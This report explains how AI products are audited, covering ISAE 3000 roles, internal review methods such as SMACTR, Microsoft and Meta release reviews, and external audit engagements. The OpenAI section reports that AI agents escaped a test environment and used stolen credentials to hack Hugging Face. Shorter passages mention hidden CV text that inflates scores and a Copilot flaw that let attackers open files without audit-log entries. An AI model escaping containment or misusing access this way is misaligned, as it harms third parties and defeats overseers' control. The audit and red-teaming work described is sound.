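# Internal Review and Independent Audit of AI Products

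## What an AI audit is and who takes part

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI product, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The products range from software that ranks job applicants to the large language models behind chatbots. Developers have their own staff check these products before and after release (internal review) and also use outside organisations (external audit). Some external audits are compulsory, such as those New York City requires where AI informs employment decisions. In other cases, developers commission the audits themselves, often from professional services firms such as Deloitte and PwC (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, *Auditing large language models*, 2023).

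The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria. Mökander and colleagues add that the auditor communicates the result to the people with a stake in it. Under these descriptions, an audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, a conclusion, and a reader who relies on the conclusion. The auditor reports a finding when the evidence falls short of the criteria.

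Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants, and employers use the scores to decide whom to interview. The vendor tells employers that the tool treats men and women equally. An auditor checking this claim first has to define the subject (which version of the tool, for which kind of job) and the criteria (what counts as equal treatment). The auditor then collects evidence, such as the scores of past applicants, reaches a conclusion, and writes a report for an employer who will use it to decide whether to buy the tool. The auditor needs criteria to draw a conclusion from the measurements, and the work would be closer to advice if no reader relied on the result.

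Researchers use the word "audit" loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the company's processes. In accounting, "assurance" means how much confidence an auditor's conclusion is meant to give readers, and it comes in levels. A literature review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), found that about two thirds of the AI "audits" it covered were concepts or proposals, and that fewer than 5% of the studies cited an established standard or certification.

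### What AI took from financial auditing

Accountants audited company books long before anyone audited software. Mökander and colleagues date AI auditing as a research field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. Buyers of AI products face a problem that financial auditors had already worked on for buyers of company shares, because the people who know the facts also gain from a favourable account of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publishing everything would not solve this problem, because many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An independent auditor can examine the confidential material and publish only a conclusion.

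In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Shea Brown (2026) of the audit firm BABL AI argues that accounting's relation between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion carries over to AI audits, whatever the claim is about. Brown has a stake in the argument, since BABL AI sells AI audits and lobbied the European Commission to base its audit rules for very large online platforms on accountants' standards, which the Commission did. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a set of accounts, can give different outputs on different runs, and auditors have not settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

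### The five roles

The standard that Brown and the Commission had in mind is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The IAASB, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, wrote it for examinations of anything other than historical financial information, which leaves room for a greenhouse gas statement, a company's compliance with a law, or a piece of software. It names five roles:

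- The **responsible party** answers for the thing under examination. In the hiring example this is the vendor.
- The **measurer or evaluator** applies the criteria to it, for instance by working out what share of men and of women the tool recommends. The vendor's data scientists could do this, or a specialist firm.
- The **engaging party** hires the auditor.
- The **practitioner** is the auditor, who gathers evidence and issues the conclusion.
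- The **intended users** are the people whom the auditor expects to use the report: employers, perhaps a regulator or a group that represents applicants.

One organisation can hold several of the five roles in an audit. The IAASB requires at least three parties (practitioner, responsible party and intended users) and bars the practitioner from being the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The vendor, by contrast, may be responsible for the tool, measure it, hire the auditor and use the report, provided that it is not the only intended user. A developer-pays audit, in which the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, is therefore an ordinary arrangement under ISAE 3000, and protection against bias has to come from separate rules on the auditor's independence.

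What an auditor's opinion covers depends on who does the measuring. If the vendor calculates the selection rates and the auditor checks them, accountants call this an attestation engagement, and the opinion may cover only whether the vendor's figures contain a material misstatement. If the auditor calculates the rates, it is a direct engagement, and the opinion concerns the tool itself. An employer who reads "independently audited" in a brochure cannot tell which of the two took place.

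Brown describes another arrangement, in which a regulator or corporate customer both commissions the audit and relies on it, while a technical firm does the measuring. The responsible party can also change. If an employer sets its own pass mark and rejects everyone who scores below it, the employer is responsible for that decision, and an audit of the vendor's scores does not cover it.

### First-, second- and third-party audits

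ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer. Independent auditing organisations carry out third-party audits, which include certification audits and statutory or regulatory audits. For the hiring tool, an audit by the vendor's compliance team would be first-party, an audit by a large employer checking its supplier before renewing a contract would be second-party, and an audit by a certification body or government agency would be third-party.

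A vendor that hires an outside firm to carry out an internal audit on its behalf has still commissioned a first-party audit. To outsiders, this looks much like a third-party audit that the vendor pays for. A third-party auditor, however, is independent of the vendor and answers to readers beyond it, which the auditor's name alone doesn't show. ISO also asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they audit wherever practicable, but accepts that a small organisation may not manage it.

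### Turning "ethical" into something checkable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) divides AI audits into ethical, legal and technical types, which a single audit can combine. Ethical audits need the most work before an auditor can start, because someone must first turn "ethical" into specific criteria. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Reliable criteria give reasonably consistent results when different auditors apply them in similar circumstances. Complete criteria omit nothing that could affect the reader's decision, so a test for sex bias alone might not satisfy an employer who also worries about race. For hiring software, Brown says that nobody can audit the claim that a system is fair, but an auditor can check whether its selection rates for different groups stay within a defined tolerance.

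Suppose the tool recommends 40 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.75 of the men's. The auditor has a finding if the criterion requires the lower rate to be at least 0.8 of the higher, but the tool passes on the same evidence if the threshold is 0.7.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. An auditor might instead swap male and female names on otherwise identical applications and see whether the scores change. The tool could pass that test and fail the first one, for example because it marks down career breaks and more of the women have had them. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness exclude one another and that choosing between them is a question of values. More evidence will not settle that question, so a legislator, the vendor or the tool's customers must choose before the auditor begins, and readers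 of the report need to know who did. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose when the intended users helped select the criteria.

Brown reports that someone usually has to write the criteria for each AI audit, because few recognised bodies have issued any that deal with how a system behaves. Companies, campaigners and others who wrote to the US telecommunications agency, NTIA, disagreed on whether independent audits were possible before recognised criteria existed, according to its *AI System Evaluations* (2024). Accountants say such audits are possible, because ISAE 3000 permits purpose-made criteria if the auditor judges them suitable. But two vendors with clean reports may then have met quite different tests, and a vendor that writes lenient criteria can buy a report that is accurate but misleading, which critics call "audit-washing".

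### Tests, red-teaming, impact assessments and certificates

A vendor might show an employer documents from several other activities, with an audit report or instead of one. These activities differ in who does the work and how much a reader can conclude from the documents.

| Activity | Who does it | Against what | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The vendor's engineers or outside testers | A task or benchmark, such as how well scores predict later job performance | How well the tool did on that task |
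| Red-teaming | Staff or outsiders who act as attackers | No fixed list; they hunt for failures, such as hidden text in a CV that raises its score | These failures exist; others may too |
| Impact assessment | Usually the vendor or the employer | The people the tool could affect and the harms that could reach them | Which harms the company foresees and what it plans to do about them |
| Certification | An outside body, on the basis of an audit | A published standard | The product or management system met the standard when the body examined it |
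| Audit | An auditor independent of the thing under audit | Criteria fixed beforehand | How far the tool or the company meets those criteria |

Results from one of these activities can inform another. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or describes a system or company, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and an auditor may do both. The vendor's own test results and impact assessment can serve as evidence, and in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA expects independent evaluations often to begin with such self-assessments. The auditor adds a judgement on whether the evidence is good enough and whether it meets the criteria. If a vendor supplies only benchmark scores, the employer has to make that judgement.

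Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, shows that a company's policies, risk processes and documentation conform to the standard. Brown stresses that a certified company can still sell a hiring model with biased outputs, because the certifier examined its management system, not the model.

### Governance, model and product in use

Brown's warning concerns what the auditor examined, and Mökander and colleagues distinguish three things an auditor can examine. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the organisation's procedures, lines of accountability and quality management. In a model audit, the auditor assesses a trained model's capabilities and limits before anyone adapts it to a particular use. In an application audit, the auditor examines the product built on the model, including whether its purpose is lawful and what effects it has over time.

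Suppose the hiring vendor licenses its language model from a larger developer instead of training its own. A governance auditor might ask who at the vendor can stop a release and look for records that this person has done so. A model auditor would go to the larger developer and test properties of the model such as its robustness to unexpected inputs or how easily an attacker can extract personal data from it. Neither auditor would learn how the finished tool treats a 55-year-old who applies for a warehouse job. To find that out, somebody has to examine the product in use, with real or realistic applicants.

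Mökander and colleagues designed the scheme for large language models and proposed governance audits only for the companies that develop them, because they thought it too hard to extend such audits to the many firms that build products on these models. Brundage and colleagues, who write about the most advanced developers, focus on the organisation as a whole. They argue that an auditor who tests one model in isolation may miss risks that come from hardware, governance, and systems that a company uses internally and never releases. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. By that standard, even a careful audit of the hiring tool would not be fully credible without an audit of the licensed model, which the vendor's auditor probably cannot do because the model belongs to someone else.

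### Two hard cases

The journalist Hilke Schellmann has repeatedly tested hiring tools without asking the companies behind them. In Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann exposes the flaws in AI*, she recalls answering every question in one automated video interview with "I love teamwork" and still getting a fairly high score. In a test for *MIT Technology Review*, which Gizmodo Australia summarised, the product Curious Thing gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then read aloud from the German Wikipedia page on psychometrics and twice got 6 out of 9.

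ISO's definition does not require the auditee's consent, so the lack of it does not disqualify Schellmann. Mökander and colleagues use the term "adversarial audits" for examinations by independent actors without privileged access, and say that their main aim is to expose harms. Schellmann's tests lack a stated criterion and a systematic sample, so they show that the tool can fail badly but not how often it does. They would not count under ISAE 3000 in any case, because a reporter who commissions her own test is both the engaging party and the practitioner.

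Bloomberg reporters Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rank résumés 1,000 times. It favoured names from some demographic groups by enough to fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). The work has a subject, a criterion, a repeated procedure and a published conclusion, so it meets the definition of an audit, though its subject is narrow. The test simplified how employers hire, and it supports no conclusion about any particular employer. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, written for the interview-preparation company interviewing.io, disputed the result's statistical significance but offered to retract the criticism if Bloomberg had used a different method.

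Economists have long run these experiments, which they also call audits, on human employers, using matched résumés that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the method to 14 language models, with 24,024 paired job postings for each, and reports that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. Bloomberg's result for GPT-3.5 is therefore a poor guide to a hiring tool that runs on a newer model.

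In the other hard case, the vendor cooperates fully. It pays a consultant to look over the hiring tool, shares its data and code, and receives a private memo with suggestions. The consultant may have seen far more than any journalist, but the IAASB does not class consulting as assurance, because the client and consultant agree on the scope and the work is generally only for the client's use. The memo also need not contain a conclusion about whether the tool meets set criteria. If the consultant had applied fixed criteria and reached a conclusion, the two could have agreed to follow the principles of ISAE 3000 even with the vendor as the only reader. The report would then have to state that its use is restricted to the vendor. Neither document entitles the vendor to tell employers that the tool has passed an independent audit.

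## How companies review their own AI products

Outside auditors usually examine an AI product after its launch, when any faults have already affected people, but employees can start earlier. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out a procedure for a team of employees to audit a product while their colleagues are still building it. The audit can end with the company abandoning the product. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

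The auditors take their criteria from the company's own AI principles, which they first have to make specific to the product. The "artifacts" are documents, several of which Raji and colleagues borrowed from older safety fields. Engineers in aerospace and elsewhere use a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each, so that they can deal with the worst first. Medical device makers keep a design history file as evidence that they followed the required design steps.

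| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use and social impact assessment, both by the auditors; statement of principles and product requirements, both from the product team |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part and how; start the failure analysis | Map of the people involved; overview of the system and its development; report or transcripts of staff interviews |
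| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | Checklist by the auditors; datasheets on the training data and "model cards" on the model's uses and performance, ideally by the product team |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail in the ways already listed | Results of adversarial tests; chart ranking each risk by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and advise on release | Final risk analysis; plan for fixing problems, written jointly with the engineers; design history file; summary report |

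If the vendor of the hiring tool ran this audit before its first sale, the auditors would ask during the scoping stage who could miss out on a job because of a wrong score. Raji and colleagues want people from outside the engineering team, including members of the groups at risk, to help answer that question because engineers may not notice their own assumptions. For example, a woman who has returned to work after raising children might ask how the tool treats a gap in a CV.

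Interviews in the mapping stage could then reveal that the engineers trained the model on customers' past hiring decisions and used the length of each applicant's longest career break as an input. Each choice looked reasonable to the person who made it, but together they could teach the model to repeat old prejudices, so the auditors add this risk to the failure analysis. Next they ask for the datasheet to see how many women and older people are in the training records. If nobody has written one, the auditors may be able to make the product team write it, or they can write it themselves.

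The auditors test the model by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a career break. If the break lowers the score, the risk is likely and serious, and they put it at the top of the chart. Auditors and engineers then agree on a remedy, such as removing the variable, retraining the model and testing it again. They still have to decide how large a remaining gap between men and women is acceptable, and Raji and colleagues give no figure.

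"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" applies its audit method to two examples, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The smile detector seemed harmless, but the failure analysis found that it would exclude some people, such as autistic customers and those from cultures where people smile less for photographs. More varied training data and an opt-in screen might be enough to fix it. The company might have to cancel the child abuse tool, since a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. Both examples are invented, so they explain the method but don't show how often it would catch a real fault.

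### Product teams, risk teams and internal audit

Raji and colleagues leave open how a company decides which products to audit, and they concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Both problems depend on where the auditors sit in the company. Banks and many other listed companies divide the work by a scheme called the three lines of defence, which Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts to AI companies:

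- **Product teams** build the product and manage its risks.
- **A risk, compliance or ethics team** supplies expertise and rules, monitors the product teams and challenges them.
- **Internal audit** checks whether the other two are doing this effectively. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors.

At the hiring vendor, the product manager would be responsible for biased scores. The ethics team would decide how much scores may differ between men and women, and check the product team's figures. An internal auditor might pick twenty past releases and check whether the ethics team had reviewed each one in time, and what happened when a release failed. The auditor would not need to test the scoring model.

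"Internal audit" is a narrower term in corporate governance than in ordinary speech. A SMACTR team that sits in the ethics department and reports to a vice-president audits products internally, but it is not an internal audit function. The difference matters to directors, most of whom work part-time and depend on executives for information. When a chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report.

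The scheme is popular. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, which concerns internal audit alone, is a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. It found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of units without an audit. The sample was small, and managers may perceive a decline in risk when actual risk has not fallen.

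Critics of the scheme say that it worked badly in finance, where companies rewarded risk-takers for profits and the risk staff who should have restrained them were not independent enough or lacked the skill to object. Risk staff may also fail to notice that they see only what the product team chooses to show them. When several groups are responsible for the same risk, each may assume that another has dealt with it. Schuett agrees that these are weaknesses but thinks the results depend mostly on how a company implements the scheme.

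### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that all frontier developers should set up such a function. None seemed to have one at the time, based on the public information available to him. He argues that the people who test a model during training are often the people who build it, and they want to release it. Developers have also promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's abilities, but a pause would be extremely costly, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Internal auditors could sit in on the meetings, interview staff, read the documents and tell the board if the company is treating the process as a formality.

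Schuett also expects internal audit to keep boards better informed. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and several of them then had to resign. Schuett argues that a board with an independent source of information is less exposed to such a dispute, though he does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome at OpenAI. Finally, he argues that internal audit could help whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, and whose manager wants to release it anyway, could go to the internal auditors without going through management or taking sensitive information out of the company.

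Schuett discusses three objections to internal audit. The first is that it slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett estimates that auditors who found flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. He replies that a rushed release can cost more, as when Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. The second objection is that senior managers can gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent. Schuett offers no solution to this, but recommends outside auditors as a complement. The third is that few people know both AI and internal auditing, and that no established method for auditing a frontier developer existed when he wrote.

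*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds little evidence that anyone checks frontier developers' company-wide governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside evaluators test particular models, and security certificates cover particular controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as the only company to mention independent internal audits. It gives G42 25% on that criterion because the audits cover compliance with G42's policy, not whether the policy controls the risks.

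European rules now push companies toward Schuett's position. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not specify who does the work. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in employing a head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then decide which of them sees its most sensitive material. They add that testing a model gives such a team the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the model's safeguards. Checks on who may approve or override a release are cheaper and stay valid for longer, but they cannot show what the model is able to do.

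### Microsoft's release reviews

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), an employee who wants to release a generative AI product or feature answers a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements that apply. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 cases this way between July 2025 and June 2026.

A separate team handles what Microsoft calls Sensitive Uses. A product goes to this team if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

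- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict people's human rights, as cameras in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

A tool that ranks job applicants would presumably meet the first test. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, product teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of such uses. The office received more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, roughly a quarter of all cases since 2019. Over 30% involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

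The 2026 report is less precise about who can stop a release. Microsoft may not deploy another company's AI application for a use on its restricted list. For other uses, assessment teams review the test results at each release checkpoint. Above them, a Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer meets every quarter, and the responsible AI leaders report regularly to a committee of the board. The council's members are executives from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, so it is part of management and no substitute for internal audit. Microsoft's totals count cases submitted and don't show how often reviewers refused a product.

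At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, through which the company's parent non-profit oversees safety decisions, can halt the release of a model. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had used this authority to delay releases. The group calls this "limited evidence" that the oversight works. Other developers have been less clear about who can block a release. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies' safety frameworks had become fuller but sometimes still didn't make clear who had the authority to decide.

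Microsoft continues to review its AI products after launch. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers found that attackers could use the Copilot assistant to open files without leaving an entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million security records, reported no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault.

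### What insiders can see and change

Outside auditors often work only with a product's outputs, while employees can look at training data and unfinished versions of a model, and can change the design. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, staff noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. They made the safety filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

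The team behind Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, considered the user's context. It realised that someone who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change the advice, so it designed the product to ask follow-up questions. A tester who scored only the accuracy of each answer might have missed this problem. The developers of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, required it to get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. Microsoft chose these examples for its own report, and all three products reached users. The examples show that reviews can improve a design, but not that a reviewer can stop a product that executives want.

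Even when companies review their products well, they often publish too little of what they find. Raji and colleagues expect internal auditors to report mainly to others within the company, although outsiders could later use the documents. An employer considering the hiring tool might receive the model card but never learn that a career break lowered scores in an earlier test, or that the ethics team had asked for a longer delay.

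### Meta's automated risk reviews

Reviewers also face pressure to meet release dates. For years, human reviewers at Meta had to approve updates to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before the company could release them to billions of users. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then does its own check that it has met them. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to request a human review.

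Microsoft also sorts products by questionnaire, but sends sensitive cases to a specialist team. Under Meta's plan, product teams take over much of the risk team's work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected that launching faster with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders scrutinize each new product and regularly find problems that Meta should have taken more seriously.

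Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* also reports that the company said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, saw some merit in the plan because automation can remove duplicated work and people can only review so much. But she wanted human checks on the system.

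The documents fit poorly with Meta's assurance about low-risk decisions, because they show the company considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. They also suggest some protection for users in the European Union, where Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions. The story cannot establish whether the new process misses more problems. Allyn and Bond quote five current and former employees, three anonymously, and people who dislike a change have more reason to talk to a journalist. A better test would be to give the same past projects to the AI system and to human reviewers, then compare the risks each identified.

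### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside AI safety group, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts.

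In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied any mishandling. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had given the way he did so as the reason for his dismissal, without providing details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety, and they urged the company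 to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had shared or which policy they had broken.

Both accounts link the dismissals to the handling of information, but they differ on whether the researchers broke a rule and why OpenAI acted. Outsiders cannot settle either point without the investigation's findings, so the case does not establish that OpenAI punishes staff for unwelcome safety work. It also does not establish that other employees have become less willing to object. People with a stake in the dispute have expressed that fear, but evidence for it would have to come from current employees.

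The case shows how much power an employer has over staff who review it. OpenAI wrote the confidentiality rules, decided that the researchers had broken them and chose the penalty. Even a justified dismissal could make other reviewers cautious if they cannot tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed. Schuett's proposed internal audit function would give such staff a route to the board, but it would not remove this uncertainty for someone whose job includes talking to METR. To remove it, the company would have to write down in advance what its reviewers may share with outside evaluators and who decides in doubtful cases.

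## How an external audit runs, from contract to report

The contract between a company and its outside auditor can specify what staff may share, and it determines much of what the audit can find. Suppose a large employer will not renew its licence for the hiring tool without an independent audit, so the vendor decides to commission one.

### The steps of an engagement

The vendor invites proposals, picks a firm and agrees on a fee. It has more freedom at this step than at any later one, because firms sell very different work as "audits". Jacob Appel of the audit firm ORCAA said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered.

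Before accepting the job, the firm checks whether its staff own shares in the vendor, helped to build the tool or sell the vendor other services, any of which could be a conflict of interest. The firm makes the decision itself, but it relies partly on the vendor for an honest list of everyone who has worked on the tool. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays for the audit under strict safeguards.

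The two sides then agree on the scope, for example version 3 of the tool as six employers used it for warehouse jobs between January and June. The vendor usually proposes the scope because it knows its own products, but it could leave out a version it has doubts about. The auditor can ask for more or turn the job down. They also agree on the criteria, in this case that women's selection rate must be at least 0.8 times men's in each group of jobs. The vendor may draft the criteria, but the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable. The vendor then offers access to certain data, code, documents and interviews, and the auditor decides whether these are enough to support a conclusion.

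During fieldwork the auditor chooses the tests. It might recalculate the vendor's selection rates from the scores of all 6,000 applicants, then trace 100 scores back to the employers' records to check that nobody has removed awkward cases. The vendor still supplies most of the evidence and is responsible for its honesty. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers the hiring tool pymetrics, the vendor is responsible for submitting documents free of misrepresentation, and the lead auditor is responsible for giving an opinion on the vendor's assertions.

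The auditor then sends the vendor a draft. Suppose the draft reports that women were selected for night-shift jobs at 0.71 times the rate of men. The vendor can point out factual errors, such as an employer counted twice, and can write a response, but the auditor decides whether to change the finding. If the vendor retrains the model, the auditor must either test the new version or state clearly that the conclusion covers only the old one.

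Only the auditor decides on the conclusion and signs it. Unless a law or the contract specifies what must be published, the vendor usually decides, and the vendor writes its own press release. The employer in this example would benefit from asking for the full report.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The employer also needs to know how much work lies behind the signature. ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, has two levels:

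- For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states outright whether the tool met the criteria.
- For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only whether anything came up that suggests a material failure.

A failure is material if it could affect the reader's decision. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask the data scientists how they produced the selection rates, compare the rates with last year's, and investigate only what looks odd. Reasonable assurance requires something closer to recalculating the rates and tracing them to the employers' records. The standard doesn't set a percentage for either level of assurance.

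At both levels, the auditor can give a clean (positive), qualified or adverse (negative) conclusion, or decline to give one if there isn't enough evidence. Accountants sometimes call the wording of a clean limited-assurance conclusion "negative assurance" because it takes the form "nothing came to our attention", but the conclusion is still favorable.

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Sample for the hiring tool |
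|---|---|---|
| Clean, reasonable assurance | The evidence supports the claim | "In our opinion, version 3 met the 0.8 criterion in all material respects." |
| Clean, limited assurance | A smaller amount of work raised no serious doubt | "Based on our work, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that version 3 materially failed the 0.8 criterion." |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, or a gap in the evidence, but it affects only part of the subject | "Except for night-shift jobs, where women's selection rate was 0.71 of men's, in our opinion version 3 met the 0.8 criterion in all material respects." |
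| Adverse | Material failures run through the whole subject | "Women's selection rate was below 0.8 of men's in five of the six job groups. In our opinion, version 3 did not meet the criterion." |
| Disclaimer | Too much evidence is missing | "The vendor had deleted the scores of rejected applicants. We therefore express no conclusion." |

The samples for the qualified and adverse conclusions are at the level of reasonable assurance.

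Some firms also offer agreed-upon procedures. The vendor and the auditor agree on a list of checks, and the auditor carries out only those and reports the results. The report might read: "We recalculated the selection rates of the 500 applicants on the vendor's list. The rate was 40% for men and 31% for women." It gives no overall opinion because the auditor has not judged whether the checks are enough to support one. For example, the vendor's list might leave out thousands of applicants. Readers have to draw their own conclusions, and a reader who knew the criterion would notice that 31 is less than 0.8 of 40.

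### An early proposal for AI audits

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts accountants' audit procedure to AI. Its authors, who had carried out such audits themselves, call their version a "criterion audit". The auditor uses public criteria to test compliance with a law or other set of norms, and publishes at least part of the result. Auditors also need standardised training and accreditation.

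The company does its own testing and submits the evidence. The auditor forms a first opinion from the documents and then checks whether they are true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The company may review the report for factual errors and material omissions. The published version shows whether the system met each criterion, and the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

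One set of audit criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools has 14 items. Eight concern the statistics on bias, the only analysis the law explicitly demands. Three concern governance, and three concern the company's risk assessment. For example, someone at the company must be accountable for the risk of bias and have enough influence to change the product.

The authors prefer that auditors check the company's tests rather than run new ones, partly because auditors who do their own testing may be too involved to judge it impartially. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Their argument is strongest where the criteria specify the tests closely, because otherwise the company can choose tests it expects to pass.

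### Kim and colleagues' assurance process

In January 2026 Rachel Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, which covers more of a product's life. It is meant to help companies improve as well as to judge them. An assessor works through four steps:

1. Identify the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities.
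2. Interview them about each stage of the product's life, from the original business case to monitoring after release, and collect the data, code, models and documents.
3. Grade each topic from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for the outcome.
4. Combine the grades into one overall rating and write a report with recommendations.

When auditors assess whether a tool fits the organisation, for instance, they base the process grade on whether the team studied how people do the job today, and the outcome grade on whether the tool is better than what it replaces. There are four overall ratings: inadequate access, failure to meet baseline expectations, compliance with the baseline only, and compliance with best practice. A company that withholds too much receives the first rating, so readers can see that it did.

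Kim and colleagues tried the process on two real systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about an already withdrawn tool for tagging business documents. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance. One employee of the private firm described "building something that no one was asking for", and another blamed pressure to show that the business was doing something with AI. An end-user at the housing agency wanted to know how the model affected people later but had no way to find out.

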